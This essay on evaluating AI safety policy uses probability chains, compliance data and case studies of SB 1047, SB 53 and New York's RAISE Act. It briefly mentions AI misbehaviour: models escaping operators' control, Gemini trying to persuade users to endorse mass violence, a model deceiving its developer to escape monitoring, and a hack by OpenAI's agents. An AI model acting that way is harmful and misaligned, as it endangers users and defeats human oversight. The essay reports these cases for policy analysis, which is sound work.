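# Why Enacted AI Policy May Not Reduce Risk, and Which Later Indicators Show Whether It Has

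## What a policy milestone is and what it stands in for

A policy milestone is an observable event in making or carrying out a policy that people treat as a sign of progress towards lower risk. In AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, typical milestones are the passage of a bill, the opening of a government office to test AI models, or a declaration that states sign at a summit. Campaigners work towards these events, often for years, and philanthropic funders pay for the campaigns. Both ultimately want to reduce the chance of harms such as AI helping someone build a biological weapon or people losing control of AI systems. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so people use milestones to stand in for it.

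*Regulating for effectiveness*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives the example of the European Commission's Vehicle General Safety Regulation, which began to apply in 2022 and aimed to prevent 25,000 deaths and 140,000 serious injuries over sixteen years. Officials can compare that aim with crash statistics because crashes happen every day. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, would be rare, and perhaps happen only once. If a law prevents it, the year in which it would have happened looks like any other. Waiting for the final result doesn't help, since the only unmistakable result would be the disaster itself, so people judge progress by what happens earlier.

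A good deal of money depends on these judgements. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running table of grantmakers' budgets, puts the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving at $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy's corresponding figures are $60 million and $350 million. These sums cover technical research and training as well as policy, so only part of the money depends on judging political events correctly.

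A few laws and agencies dominate the discussion. SB 1047 was a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 requires frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to publish safety information and report certain incidents. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, described it as a weaker sequel to SB 1047 in *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law?*, called it the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI systems. The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, with special duties for providers of the most powerful models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute,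 is the federal body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute.

### Outputs, outcomes and impacts

People who evaluate public programmes use "outputs", "outcomes" and "impacts" as standard terms. The *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), a standard reference from the OECD and the Islamic Development Bank, defines outputs as the products and services that result from an intervention. Outcomes are the short- and medium-term effects of those outputs, and impacts are the ultimate effects or longer-term changes. In AI policy, an output is what the policy process produces, such as a law or an agency. An outcome is the resulting change in behaviour, and an impact is the change in harm or risk that follows.

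An imaginary state law requires every company that trains very large AI models to tell a state office, within ten days, whenever one of its models has given someone real help with a weapon or has escaped its operators' control. The statute, the office and its reporting form are outputs. Outcomes begin inside the companies, when engineers start to log incidents they used to ignore, the legal department sends the forms in on time, and perhaps one firm delays a release after the office circulates an account of what went wrong at a competitor. The impact would be fewer or milder incidents and a lower probability of disaster.

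One level does not automatically lead to the next. The glossary calls the conditions that must hold in between "assumptions" and notes that they are untested. Here they include that companies notice incidents, that they do not define "incident" so narrowly as to avoid reporting them, and that somebody in the office understands the reports and has the power to act on them. The EU has a real duty of this kind, which requires providers of the most powerful models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that such duties are valuable because they keep regulators from being unaware of dangers inside the companies, and that this one depends on a single definition. The first point is persuasive, but a better-informed regulator is an outcome, and whether the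 risk falls depends on what the regulator does next.

A count of reports would not settle the matter either. If the imaginary office receives four reports in its first year and twenty in its second, the models may have become more dangerous, or the companies more honest. An indicator is "always approximate only", in the words of the glossary, and needs interpretation even when the measurement is accurate.

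The same event can also count as an output or an outcome, depending on the point of view. The glossary limits outputs to what the implementing team controls. A campaign group controls its briefings, draft clauses and meetings with legislators' staff, but not whether a bill passes, so it can properly count a passed bill as an outcome. For the public, the bill is only an output. The group can therefore honestly report an outcome even when the risk has not changed.

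A bill is enacted when it becomes law, after passage and any required signature. The implementation gap is the difference between what an enacted policy requires and what companies and officials do. For example, there is an implementation gap if the imaginary law requires reports within ten days and they arrive after sixty. The OECD makes the same distinction between a rule that works on paper and one that works in practice.

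A law can also fail when companies fully comply with it. *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), from Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research and policy, uses the term "regulatory mismatch" for rules that do not remedy the risk that prompted them. It includes mandatory disclosure among the popular proposals that policymakers should examine for such problems before adopting them. For example, every company might report the listed incidents on time while the dangerous ones fall outside the statute's list, and stricter enforcement would not fix this.

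### The steps from passage to lower risk

Between the vote and a lower risk there are seven steps, and the imaginary reporting law could stall at any of them.

1. Passage: the legislature votes for the bill in a form that still contains the reporting duty.
2. Signature and survival: the governor signs it, and afterwards no court blocks it, no later legislature guts it and no federal law displaces it (lawyers call this last event preemption).
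3. Adequate coverage: the definitions and thresholds reach most of the dangerous activity. If the duty starts at a certain amount of computing power, a dangerous model that needed less of it escapes.
4. A working agency: the office has a budget, and staff who can tell a serious report from a trivial one.
5. Rules in force: the start date has arrived, the office has issued its form and any detailed rules, and it can lawfully penalise a company that ignores them.
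6. Compliance: companies change how they detect and handle incidents. Producing the documents without changing the practice is paper compliance.
7. A real effect on risk: a disaster becomes less likely than it would have been without the law.

These steps do not always happen in order. Drafters settle most of a law's coverage before anyone votes, and companies sometimes adjust before they have to. An agency can also operate without a binding rule. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (Founders Pledge, 2026) notes that CAISI and UK AISI test models before release but operate voluntarily. Even so, signing a law completes only part of the second step, and each later step could fail, so enactment should lower an estimate of risk by less than it would if the law were certain to work as intended.

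The seventh step is hard to establish even when it has happened. Incidents might decline after the imaginary law takes effect because developers found better training methods that year, or because their customers changed. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, made the related point in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) that it takes careful research to pinpoint what a particular regulatory procedure has done. For such cases, evaluators use the more modest concept of contribution, which is the part one intervention plays alongside others in producing a result. Contribution is probably the most anyone could show for a single state's AI law.

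### What advocates and funders report as wins

On the day California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's co-sponsors, published *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), which described the signature as "concluding a multi-year campaign of advocacy for AI safety in the state". In Tech Policy Press's *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, Encode AI, another co-sponsor, spoke of "a notable win", and Tech Oversight California of "a key victory". The Governor's announcement celebrated a different achievement in its title, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Project Liberty, which campaigns for a better internet, called its newsletter on the law *From veto to victory* (2025), but added that enforcement and impact remained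 to be seen.

Annual reviews are better evidence of what a group values than statements from signing day, because the writers have a whole year to choose from, while a signing-day statement could hardly report anything later than the signature. In its review of 2024, the Center for AI Safety (2024) listed $10 million in funding for the US AI Safety Institute, which its advocacy arm had successfully lobbied for. It also gave a paragraph to SB 1047, which had failed, and reported that the bill had drawn over 4,000 supporting calls to the governor's office and more than 7,000 signatures on a petition. The Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, made New York's signing of the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, one of the main items in its December 2025 newsletter, *Wrapping up 2025* (2025).

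New agencies and government pledges count as successes too. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), policy researcher Anton Leicht reviewed two years of advocacy and found mostly "outright failures and precarious achievements". The exception among the countries Leicht surveyed was the UK, where a new government seemed to be keeping most of its predecessor's 2023 safety commitments. Leicht drew the main positive lesson from the founding of the AI safety institutes, which had built expertise quickly and met little resistance. That claim about capacity was reasonable in 2024, but Leicht was much less sure that all the activity had improved the odds of comprehensive safety legislation by, say, 2028.

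Funders' accounts are more mixed. The list of "biggest wins" in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) includes results at every level. Its global health grants have saved over 100,000 lives, which is an impact. For housing, the letter lists measures enacted in New York and California and the homes Coefficient Giving expects them to make possible. For AI, it says that Coefficient Giving helped to start the field and supported people who went on to do important work in it. The letter also states that the organisation has no single theory of change for AI, meaning no one account of how its grants lead to a good result. This makes the grants harder to compare, because a trained researcher and a passed bill can't be measured in the same unit.

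Founders Pledge comes closest to distinguishing between a law and its effect. It warns in its report that without the ability to test for the right risks and compare results, mandates give "the appearance of safety rather than the substance". One of its examples is a change in behaviour that no statute brought about. The research group FAR.AI showed that Google's Gemini model would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence. After the disclosure, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance with such requests by over 50 percentage points. By the definitions above, this is a measured outcome, but it covers one company's model and one family of requests, so how much it reduced any larger danger is unknown.

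### Many laws, and no standard for enough

Enactment is no longer rare. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and that almost 150 of them, roughly one in eight, became law. The count varies by source. In October 2025, Project Liberty cited a lower figure from the National Conference of State Legislatures, about 100 measures in 38 states.

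The total is also a poor measure of action on catastrophic risk. As Curl and Rozenshtein complain, the media call all these bills "AI legislation", though they range from deepfakes and biased decision-making software to rogue AI systems. Nearly every state, for instance, has a law against sexual deepfakes, which may do a great deal of good without addressing the dangers that worry AI safety campaigners. Not every success lasted, either. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on algorithmic discrimination that the legislature had passed. Colorado enacted one in May 2024, then delayed its provisions until at least June 2026. Federal courts blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii.

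One complaint from within the field is that nobody has agreed on what "adequate" AI governance means, so nobody can work backwards from success to find out which campaigns achieved it. The best-known trackers mostly measure how much policy exists or how prepared governments are. Stanford's AI Index follows legislative activity in 75 countries, Georgetown University's AGORA database catalogues more than 950 governance documents, and Oxford Insights ranks 195 governments by their readiness for AI. A count of laws gives a strict law that no one enforces the same weight as a modest law that companies obey. AI governance has no equivalent of banking's Basel accords, which turned the vague goal of keeping banks safe into capital requirements that an auditor can check.

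The complaint is slightly overstated. Even without a general standard, evaluators can judge a single law against its own stated purpose and ask which of the seven steps it has reached. They can do this properly only if the drafters decided in advance what to measure, and according to the OECD, less than half of its member countries build clear benchmarks and performance indicators into new rules.

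## How far a passed law should change an estimate of risk

A passed bill should lower an estimate of risk by the reduction the law would bring if everything went well, multiplied by the probability that everything does go well. To keep the arithmetic short, group the steps after passage into four stages: signature, substance kept (survival and adequate coverage), implementation (a working agency and rules in force) and obedience. Then:

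expected cut in risk = P(signed) × P(substance kept, if signed) × P(implemented, if signed and kept) × P(obeyed, if signed, kept and implemented) × effect if all four hold

In an invented example, a law has a 0.8 probability of being signed and a 0.6 probability of clearing each of the other three stages. If it clears all four, it cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5% of its current level, so someone who estimates that risk at 10% would lower the estimate to 9.5%. The probability of clearing all four is 0.173, so on the day of the vote the expected cut is about 0.86% of the current risk, which lowers the estimate from 10% to 9.91%.

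| Latest stage confirmed | Chance that the remaining stages succeed | Expected cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 17.3% | 0.86% |
| Signed | 21.6% | 1.08% |
| Substance kept | 36% | 1.8% |
| Implemented | 60% | 3% |
| Obeyed | 100% | 5% |

At passage, the expected cut in risk is about a sixth of its full value. The signature adds only 0.22 percentage points because it was already likely, while confirmed compliance, the last step, adds two. Early on, bad news should change the estimate more than good news, since a veto would lower the expected cut from 0.86% to zero.

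Estimates may also have included part of the law's effect before the vote. If observers gave the bill an even chance of passing, the expected cut was already 0.43%, and passage adds only another 0.43%. If everyone expected it to pass, the vote should barely change the estimate.

Scholars of public administration have argued about this kind of arithmetic for decades. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973) compared carrying out a programme to multiplying the probabilities that each step succeeds. By this method, twenty steps that each have a 95% chance of success have only a 36% chance of all succeeding. Alexander (1989) described the paradox that this reasoning makes it surprising when any federal programme succeeds, but found that the result depended on the model's assumptions, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special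 case of implementation.

The first two objections also apply to the table above. Changing each 0.6 to 0.4 gives an expected cut in risk at passage of 0.26%, while changing each to 0.8 gives about 2%, eight times as much. The result is too sensitive to these inputs for its second decimal place to be reliable. The chain is still useful because people who expect a law to reduce risk have to specify which stages they expect to go well, and others can then dispute a particular number.

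### Failures that cluster and laws that half work

An analyst has to estimate each probability in the chain assuming that the earlier stages succeeded, because one cause often produces several failures. For example, a new administration hostile to the law can cut an agency's budget, leave the detailed rules unwritten and drop the cases that would have made companies take notice.

Suppose half of all safety laws have powerful supporters and half have none. A law with supporters has a 90% chance of clearing each of the last three stages, and a law without them has a 30% chance. About 73% of the laws with supporters and 3% of the others then clear all three stages, which is 38% of laws overall. Multiplying the 60% average for each stage would give only 22%, which is too low because success at one stage is evidence of success at the next. A law whose substance has survived is more likely to have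 supporters, so its chance of implementation rises from 60% to 75%.

Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, added conditional probabilities to the older model and reached markedly more optimistic conclusions about implementation. Bowen also allowed for repeated attempts. If the agency in the invented example has a 60% chance of implementing the law and gets a second, independent try, its chance rises to 84%, and the expected cut at passage rises from 0.86% to 1.21%. But success at one stage can also make success at another less likely. A law that keeps its toughest duties gives companies more reason to resist, so they may be less likely than average to obey it.

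Partial success requires a different correction to the estimate. In *Beyond the brick wall of policy implementation*, McKenzie and Althaus criticize implementation studies for using only two categories, success and failure. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all companies obey a law, a 40% chance that half of them do, and a 30% chance that none do. Someone who counts only complete obedience will enter 0.3 in the chain, although on average half the companies obey. Entering 0.5 is better if the benefit is proportional to the share of companies that obey. It might not be, because if four of five frontier developers obey and the fifth is the reckless one, most of the danger remains.

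### Discounts that evaluators have used

GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends grants, has had to make these discounts when looking for ways to improve public health rules in poorer countries. In its *Public Health Regulation Update* (2021), GiveWell wrote that it expected less impact from regulation because rules are often poorly followed or enforced. It also wrote that the chance of a grant changing a regulation was a best guess, so its estimates could be far off in either direction.

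One of the grants had contributed to Nepal's decision in 2019 to deregister two pesticides that accounted for about 55% of the country's pesticide suicides. GiveWell expected this to prevent hundreds of deaths a year, but only if officials enforced the ban and people did not switch to other dangerous pesticides. A Nepali researcher had found that 6.5% of the pesticides used in the country were bought illegally, which was a reason for caution about enforcement.

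Research on campaigns for farm animals provides a more detailed discount. Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* assesses companies' promises to stop using eggs from caged hens, or to buy meat from chickens kept in better conditions. Like laws, these promises cost little to announce, and the expensive changes come later. The estimate for eggs starts with the hens that the pledges cover and removes 79 to 180 million that would have been out of cages anyway. It then applies a follow-through rate of 48–84%. For meat chickens, follow-through was very uncertain, with a range of 1–94% and an average of 24%. Rethink Priorities expressed follow-through as the share of chickens that would benefit, so that the estimate would include partly kept promises.

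Later evidence on the egg pledges looks much better than the forecast. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025), written for the Humane League, a campaign group, reported that by July 2025 companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the forecast assumed that campaigners would do nothing costly to hold companies to their pledges, but campaigners kept pressing them. The 92% is also a share of pledges, not hens. When Carley Betts presented the figure online, a reader pointed out that it would overstate progress if the companies with the most hens had kept fewer of their pledges.

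Many pledges were also not yet due. According to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*, 45.7% of American laying hens were cage-free in August 2025. Rethink Priorities had calculated that the share would need to reach 62–80% by 2026 for companies to keep every American pledge. The forecast was probably too pessimistic about the pledges that came due first, but that is weaker evidence about the rest.

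Few policy campaigns publish a forecast that a later test could prove wrong. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a non-profit that campaigns against lead in paint, published one for Malawi and later checked it. Malawi already had a standard against lead in paint, but officials had never put it into practice because they did not know that local paint contained lead. In January 2022 LEEP projected that non-compliance, measured by market share, would fall by 53% by 2023. In September 2023 its staff and the Malawi Bureau of Standards bought 20 cans of paint from shops in Blantyre and had them tested. LEEP's *Malawi follow-up study results* reports that brands selling lead paint had 24% of the market, down from 67% in 2021, a fall of about 64%. The market shares are rough estimates, and LEEP was checking its own programme.

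Most of the improvement in Malawi came from a single brand with about 45% of the market. In Pakistan, the difference between counting companies equally and weighting them by market share was even larger. LEEP's *Pakistan Follow-up Paint Study Results* (2025) reports that samples from 25 brands had no detectable lead and that 59 brands still used lead. Only 30% of the brands passed, but they had about 59% of the market. The brands still using lead had 7%, and informal manufacturers had the rest. A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so an average compliance rate could mislead in the same way.

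### Why the laws that pass are weaker than the bills introduced

The chain so far has treated the effect of a law as fixed, but a bill's strength also influences whether it passes. Suppose legislators introduce 100 strong bills and 100 weak ones. Each strong bill would reduce risk by 10 units and has a 10% chance of passing, while each weak one would reduce it by 1 unit and has a 50% chance. The average effect of the bills introduced is 5.5 units. If ten strong bills and fifty weak ones become law, the average effect of those sixty laws is only 2.5 units. The average falls because strong bills fail more often, even though no bill was weakened. Anyone who judges the laws by the average bill introduced will therefore overestimate how much they reduce risk.

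If a strong bill has a 10% chance of passing and would reduce risk by 10 units, its expected value is 1 unit. If a weak bill has a 50% chance and would reduce risk by 1 unit, its expected value is 0.5. A campaign group that backs ten strong bills can therefore expect one victory and 10 units of risk reduction, while a group that backs ten weak bills can expect five victories and 5 units. A funder who counts victories will prefer the second group and may even drop the first, which has a 35% chance of winning none of its bills.

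Weakening a bill can still be the right decision. *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981) develops a theory of policy choice in which the chance of adoption depends on who gains, who loses and by how much. It also examines ten pieces of environmental legislation for devices that spread the costs and benefits, such as phasing a law in or coupling it with other legislation. In the invented example, an amendment that reduced a strong bill's effect from 10 to 6 but raised its chance of passing from 10% to 30% would increase the expected effect from 1 to 1.8. A count of passed bills would be the same whether the amended bill's effect was 6 or 1.

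Rewarding campaigners for passing laws increases the number of laws but makes that number an even weaker indicator of safety. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If funders base grants on passed bills, campaigners have a reason to choose bills that will pass and to accept amendments they would otherwise have fought.

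### What high compliance can hide

The same selection can mislead people who wait for compliance data before concluding that a law has worked. The classic argument comes from the study of treaties. In the early 1990s a group of scholars found that states generally comply with international agreements, mostly for reasons other than punishment. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted this finding but disputed what the scholars had inferred from it, because states choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose those that require little more than they would have done anyway.

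They illustrated the mistake with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The players make about the same small number of mistakes in both, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. To learn anything from the mistakes, she would have to control for the difficulty of the music.

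For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is depth of cooperation, which Downs and colleagues define as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries that each charge 100% tariffs agree to cut them. Each gains from the deal but would gain more by cheating, and the temptation grows faster than the benefit as the cuts get deeper. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. States unwilling to punish each other will therefore make shallow agreements and keep them.

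The historical record partly supports this. Downs and colleagues note that SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of weapons to rise by 50–70%, roughly what both sides had already planned. Where cooperation deepened, as in world trade and the European Union, enforcement also became stronger.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues criticised, argued that most violations come from ambiguous terms, a lack of capacity or social and economic change, so technical help and open discussion do more good than punishment. They added that transparency alone deters cheating, because a state that expects discovery has less to gain. Downs and colleagues answered that discovery matters because of the reaction it provokes. They conceded that their argument "fizzles" if states seldom face a real temptation to cheat, and that this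 is hard to establish because nobody can directly observe what states want. They also acknowledged that some deep arms agreements had no enforcement provisions, including one that cut strategic warheads by 40%, though the collapse of the Soviet Union makes it hard to say what would have happened otherwise.

The point about selection holds even if the critics are right about punishment. Whatever makes parties comply, a compliance rate alone doesn't show how much they had to change their behavior. Later work has tried to measure the effects of treaties directly. Companies can't opt out of national and state laws the way countries can decline to join treaties, but they do lobby over the text, and legislators have their own reasons to avoid rules that companies will openly defy.

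In the probability chain, news that companies are obeying a law should therefore raise the estimated chance of obedience and lower the estimated effect of obedience. Suppose a new law is equally likely to be deep, with a 30% chance of obedience and a 5% cut in risk if obeyed, or shallow, with a 90% chance and a 0.5% cut. Before anyone knows how companies will behave, the expected cut is about 1%. If they all obey, the law is three times as likely to be shallow as deep, and the expected cut rises to about 1.6%. Someone who kept the even odds after learning that companies obeyed would expect 2.75%. An evaluator can avoid much of this guesswork by recording what companies were doing before the law took effect.

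### Whether the law would have passed anyway

An estimate of risk depends on what a law does, regardless of who brought it about. A funder also needs to know what difference the grant made. If a campaign raised a bill's chance of passing from 30% to 40%, and the bill passed, there is a one-in-four chance that the campaign was decisive. The campaign's expected share of the 0.86% cut in the first example is then about 0.22%. If the group behind it claims credit for the whole cut, it overstates its expected effect fourfold, and if several groups do this, their claims add up to more than the law's total effect.

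In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), political scientist Steven Teles and policy researcher Mark Schmitt doubted that anyone could calculate such shares. They compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a limit on carbon emissions with tradable permits. Both had years of preparation, a great deal of money and wide coalitions. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt suggested that the difference may have been mostly luck. They concluded that evaluation is a craft, closer to an intelligence analyst's work than to a controlled experiment. They advised funders to judge a whole portfolio of grants over many years, and to assess how well an organisation adapts rather than whether it reached its interim goals.

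That advice protects groups that back strong bills and usually lose. It also relies heavily on the judgement of grant officers, who may be friends with the people they are assessing. As a compromise, a later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review offered a checklist of nine conditions, such as effective champions and good timing, meant to complement expert judgement. A probability chain can do the same if the evaluator writes the numbers down before the outcome is known.

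Evaluators also credit a programme for how much sooner it brings about a change. LEEP assumes that its programme in Pakistan brings change in the paint market forward by five years, and claims credit only for the children protected in those years. An AI law that arrives five years early is worth a great deal if developers build the first very dangerous systems in that period, but perhaps little if they build them a decade later.

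A campaign can also do harm. Leicht argued in 2024 that smaller AI accidents would probably have drawn attention to the problem without any campaign, whereas the early push for legislation had helped to create an organised and well-funded opposition. California and New York have since enacted safety laws despite this opposition, but Leicht's doubt was about laws strong enough to reduce the largest risks. Teles and Schmitt write that a modest law can let politicians feel they have dealt with a problem and leave campaigners too exhausted to continue. They also describe how American states' welfare reforms in the 1980s and early 1990s encouraged national politicians to attempt much more. A full estimate would add these effects on later laws to the chain as a separate term, which could be positive or negative.

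### Early signs and late ones

We learn most about a law's effect from the stages that take longest to observe. A governor's decision may come within weeks of the vote, and in the first example a signature raises the expected cut in risk by a quarter. Evidence of compliance raises it by two-thirds but may take years to gather. LEEP's paint tests in Malawi were two years apart. In Nepal, GiveWell made its grant in 2017 and the ban came in 2019, but in 2021 GiveWell wrote that it would need another two or three years to find out how far suicides had fallen. LEEP described its 2024 model of 13 countries as mostly predictive because enforcement had not begun in most of them.

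Funders usually have to renew or end a grant before the compliance data come in. By then, the AI models on the market may be much more capable than those the legislature had in mind. It would therefore be a mistake to wait for certainty or to treat the first available sign as final. A funder can renew a grant because the law was signed, while valuing the law at 1.08%, and revise that figure when the agency hires its staff or fails to.

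Even good evidence that a law is being obeyed can go out of date. Teles and Schmitt borrow the term "policy durability" from the political scientist Eric Patashnik for whether a reform lasts or becomes a platform for further change. Airline deregulation in the United States survived strong initial opposition because it created forces that kept it in place. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which had seemed just as momentous, was gradually undone over the following years. Teles and Schmitt accept that funders can't always wait to see how a law will fare, and recommend at least asking campaigners for a plausible plan to protect what they have won.

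## Vetoes, amendments, preemption and repeal

In the US Congress, most AI bills stall long before anyone could veto or repeal them. *From Proposals to Enactment* (2025), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, found that only 4.23% of federal AI bills had reached any final outcome. The study compared AI breakthroughs, year by year, with congressional proposals and with laws enacted in other countries, and sorted the American bills by theme. It also examined what predicts whether a bill will stall, using logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the odds of a yes-or-no result. Surprisingly, bills with more sponsors made less progress. The study concluded that the United States has plenty of AI safety proposals but rarely acts on them.

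The figure is less alarming given that Congress enacts only a few per cent of the bills introduced on any subject. Congress also passes much policy by folding small bills into large ones, such as the annual defence bill, and a count by bill number can wrongly record those small bills as failed. "Terminal outcome" includes bills that the House votes down, so it isn't the same as enactment. The result on sponsors is only a correlation, and members may readily put their names to bills that nobody expects to pass. Still, slow progress in Congress helps explain why campaigners turned to the states, where AI bills pass more often.

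### SB 1047 and the law that followed it

California's Senate approved SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, and the Assembly approved it by 48 to 16 in August. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, as well as expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It also required developers to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused deaths or serious damage, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million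 for a model at the $100 million threshold.

SB 1047 would also have imposed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power, which would have had to check who their customers were. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the bill went much further than the EU AI Act in regulating general-purpose models. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

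OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House. Eight California members of Congress also intervened, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) called this unusual for a state bill. Supporters included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Anthropic asked for changes, got some, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Before the final votes, legislators dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and replaced criminal penalties with civil ones.

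In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He said it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, while smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also commissioned a group of experts to report on how California should regulate frontier AI.

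Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the published safety framework, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It left out the shutdown duty, the ban on risky releases and the duties on computing providers. Legislators added a mandatory outside evaluation in July 2025 and removed it before the bill reached the governor. The normal deadline for reporting incidents grew from 72 hours to 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry.

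Supporters of SB 1047 can fairly reply that the campaign achieved something. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and the expert report connects the two. The report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 includes all of these except outside evaluation. Without SB 1047 and its veto, the report probably wouldn't have been written, or at least not by then.

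It is harder to show that California would otherwise have had no such law. Leading AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024, months before the veto, and New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill in June 2025. According to CSIS, the American and European rules became similar because many of the same companies, researchers and civil society groups worked on all of them at once. Some kind of transparency law was therefore likely even without SB 1047. The campaign most plausibly made the law come sooner, and in the state where most of the leading developers are based.

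SB 53 also did little about one of Newsom's main objections to SB 1047, that it could miss small but dangerous models. It has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A draft would have had the attorney general propose ways to deal with smaller developers, but the final law omits that provision too. SB 53 differs from the vetoed bill mainly in that it requires less of large companies. A campaigner who had taken the veto message literally and written an equally strict bill with wider coverage would probably have lost again.

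A vetoed bill may still have some expected effect on risk, because it may lead to a successor. Suppose that the bill in the earlier invented example is vetoed, but has an even chance of leading to a law with a fifth of the 1.08% cut expected after signature. The expected cut then falls from 0.86% to about 0.11%. Wiener has not treated SB 53 as equivalent to the vetoed bill. In September 2026, after SB 53 turned out not to cover a hack by OpenAI's agents, he said that Newsom should have gone with the original.

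### The RAISE Act before and after signature

Governor Kathy Hochul did not veto New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but she negotiated amendments that removed some of its strongest provisions. The state Senate passed the bill on 12 June 2025 (Gounardes, 2025), and Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. After technology companies pressed their objections, she used "chapter amendments", changes that legislators agree to enact after the governor signs the original bill (New York Law Journal, 2025).

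Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. She complained in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 repealed the whole text and replaced it. The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature passed it, with the replacement.

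| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky releases | Ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Companies with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
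| Small models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if computing costs exceed $5 million | No separate rule |
| Size of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Overseer | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

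The deadline for reporting incidents stayed at 72 hours, with a new 24-hour deadline when someone's life is in imminent danger, but the definition of an incident changed a great deal. The bill as passed required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if the theft gave evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Under the New York State Senate's text of the amendment, unauthorised access to weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can still count without an injury, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The narrower definition may be a bigger loss than the cut in penalties, because the state has most to learn from incidents that nearly caused harm.

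Some changes made the law stronger. The new office can issue detailed rules, and large developers must pay its running costs. They must also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which the passed text did not require. A company that breaks its own safety framework violates the law. But the amended law relies much more on what companies promise in those frameworks. The passed text would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a release as unreasonably dangerous, even if the company's framework allowed it.

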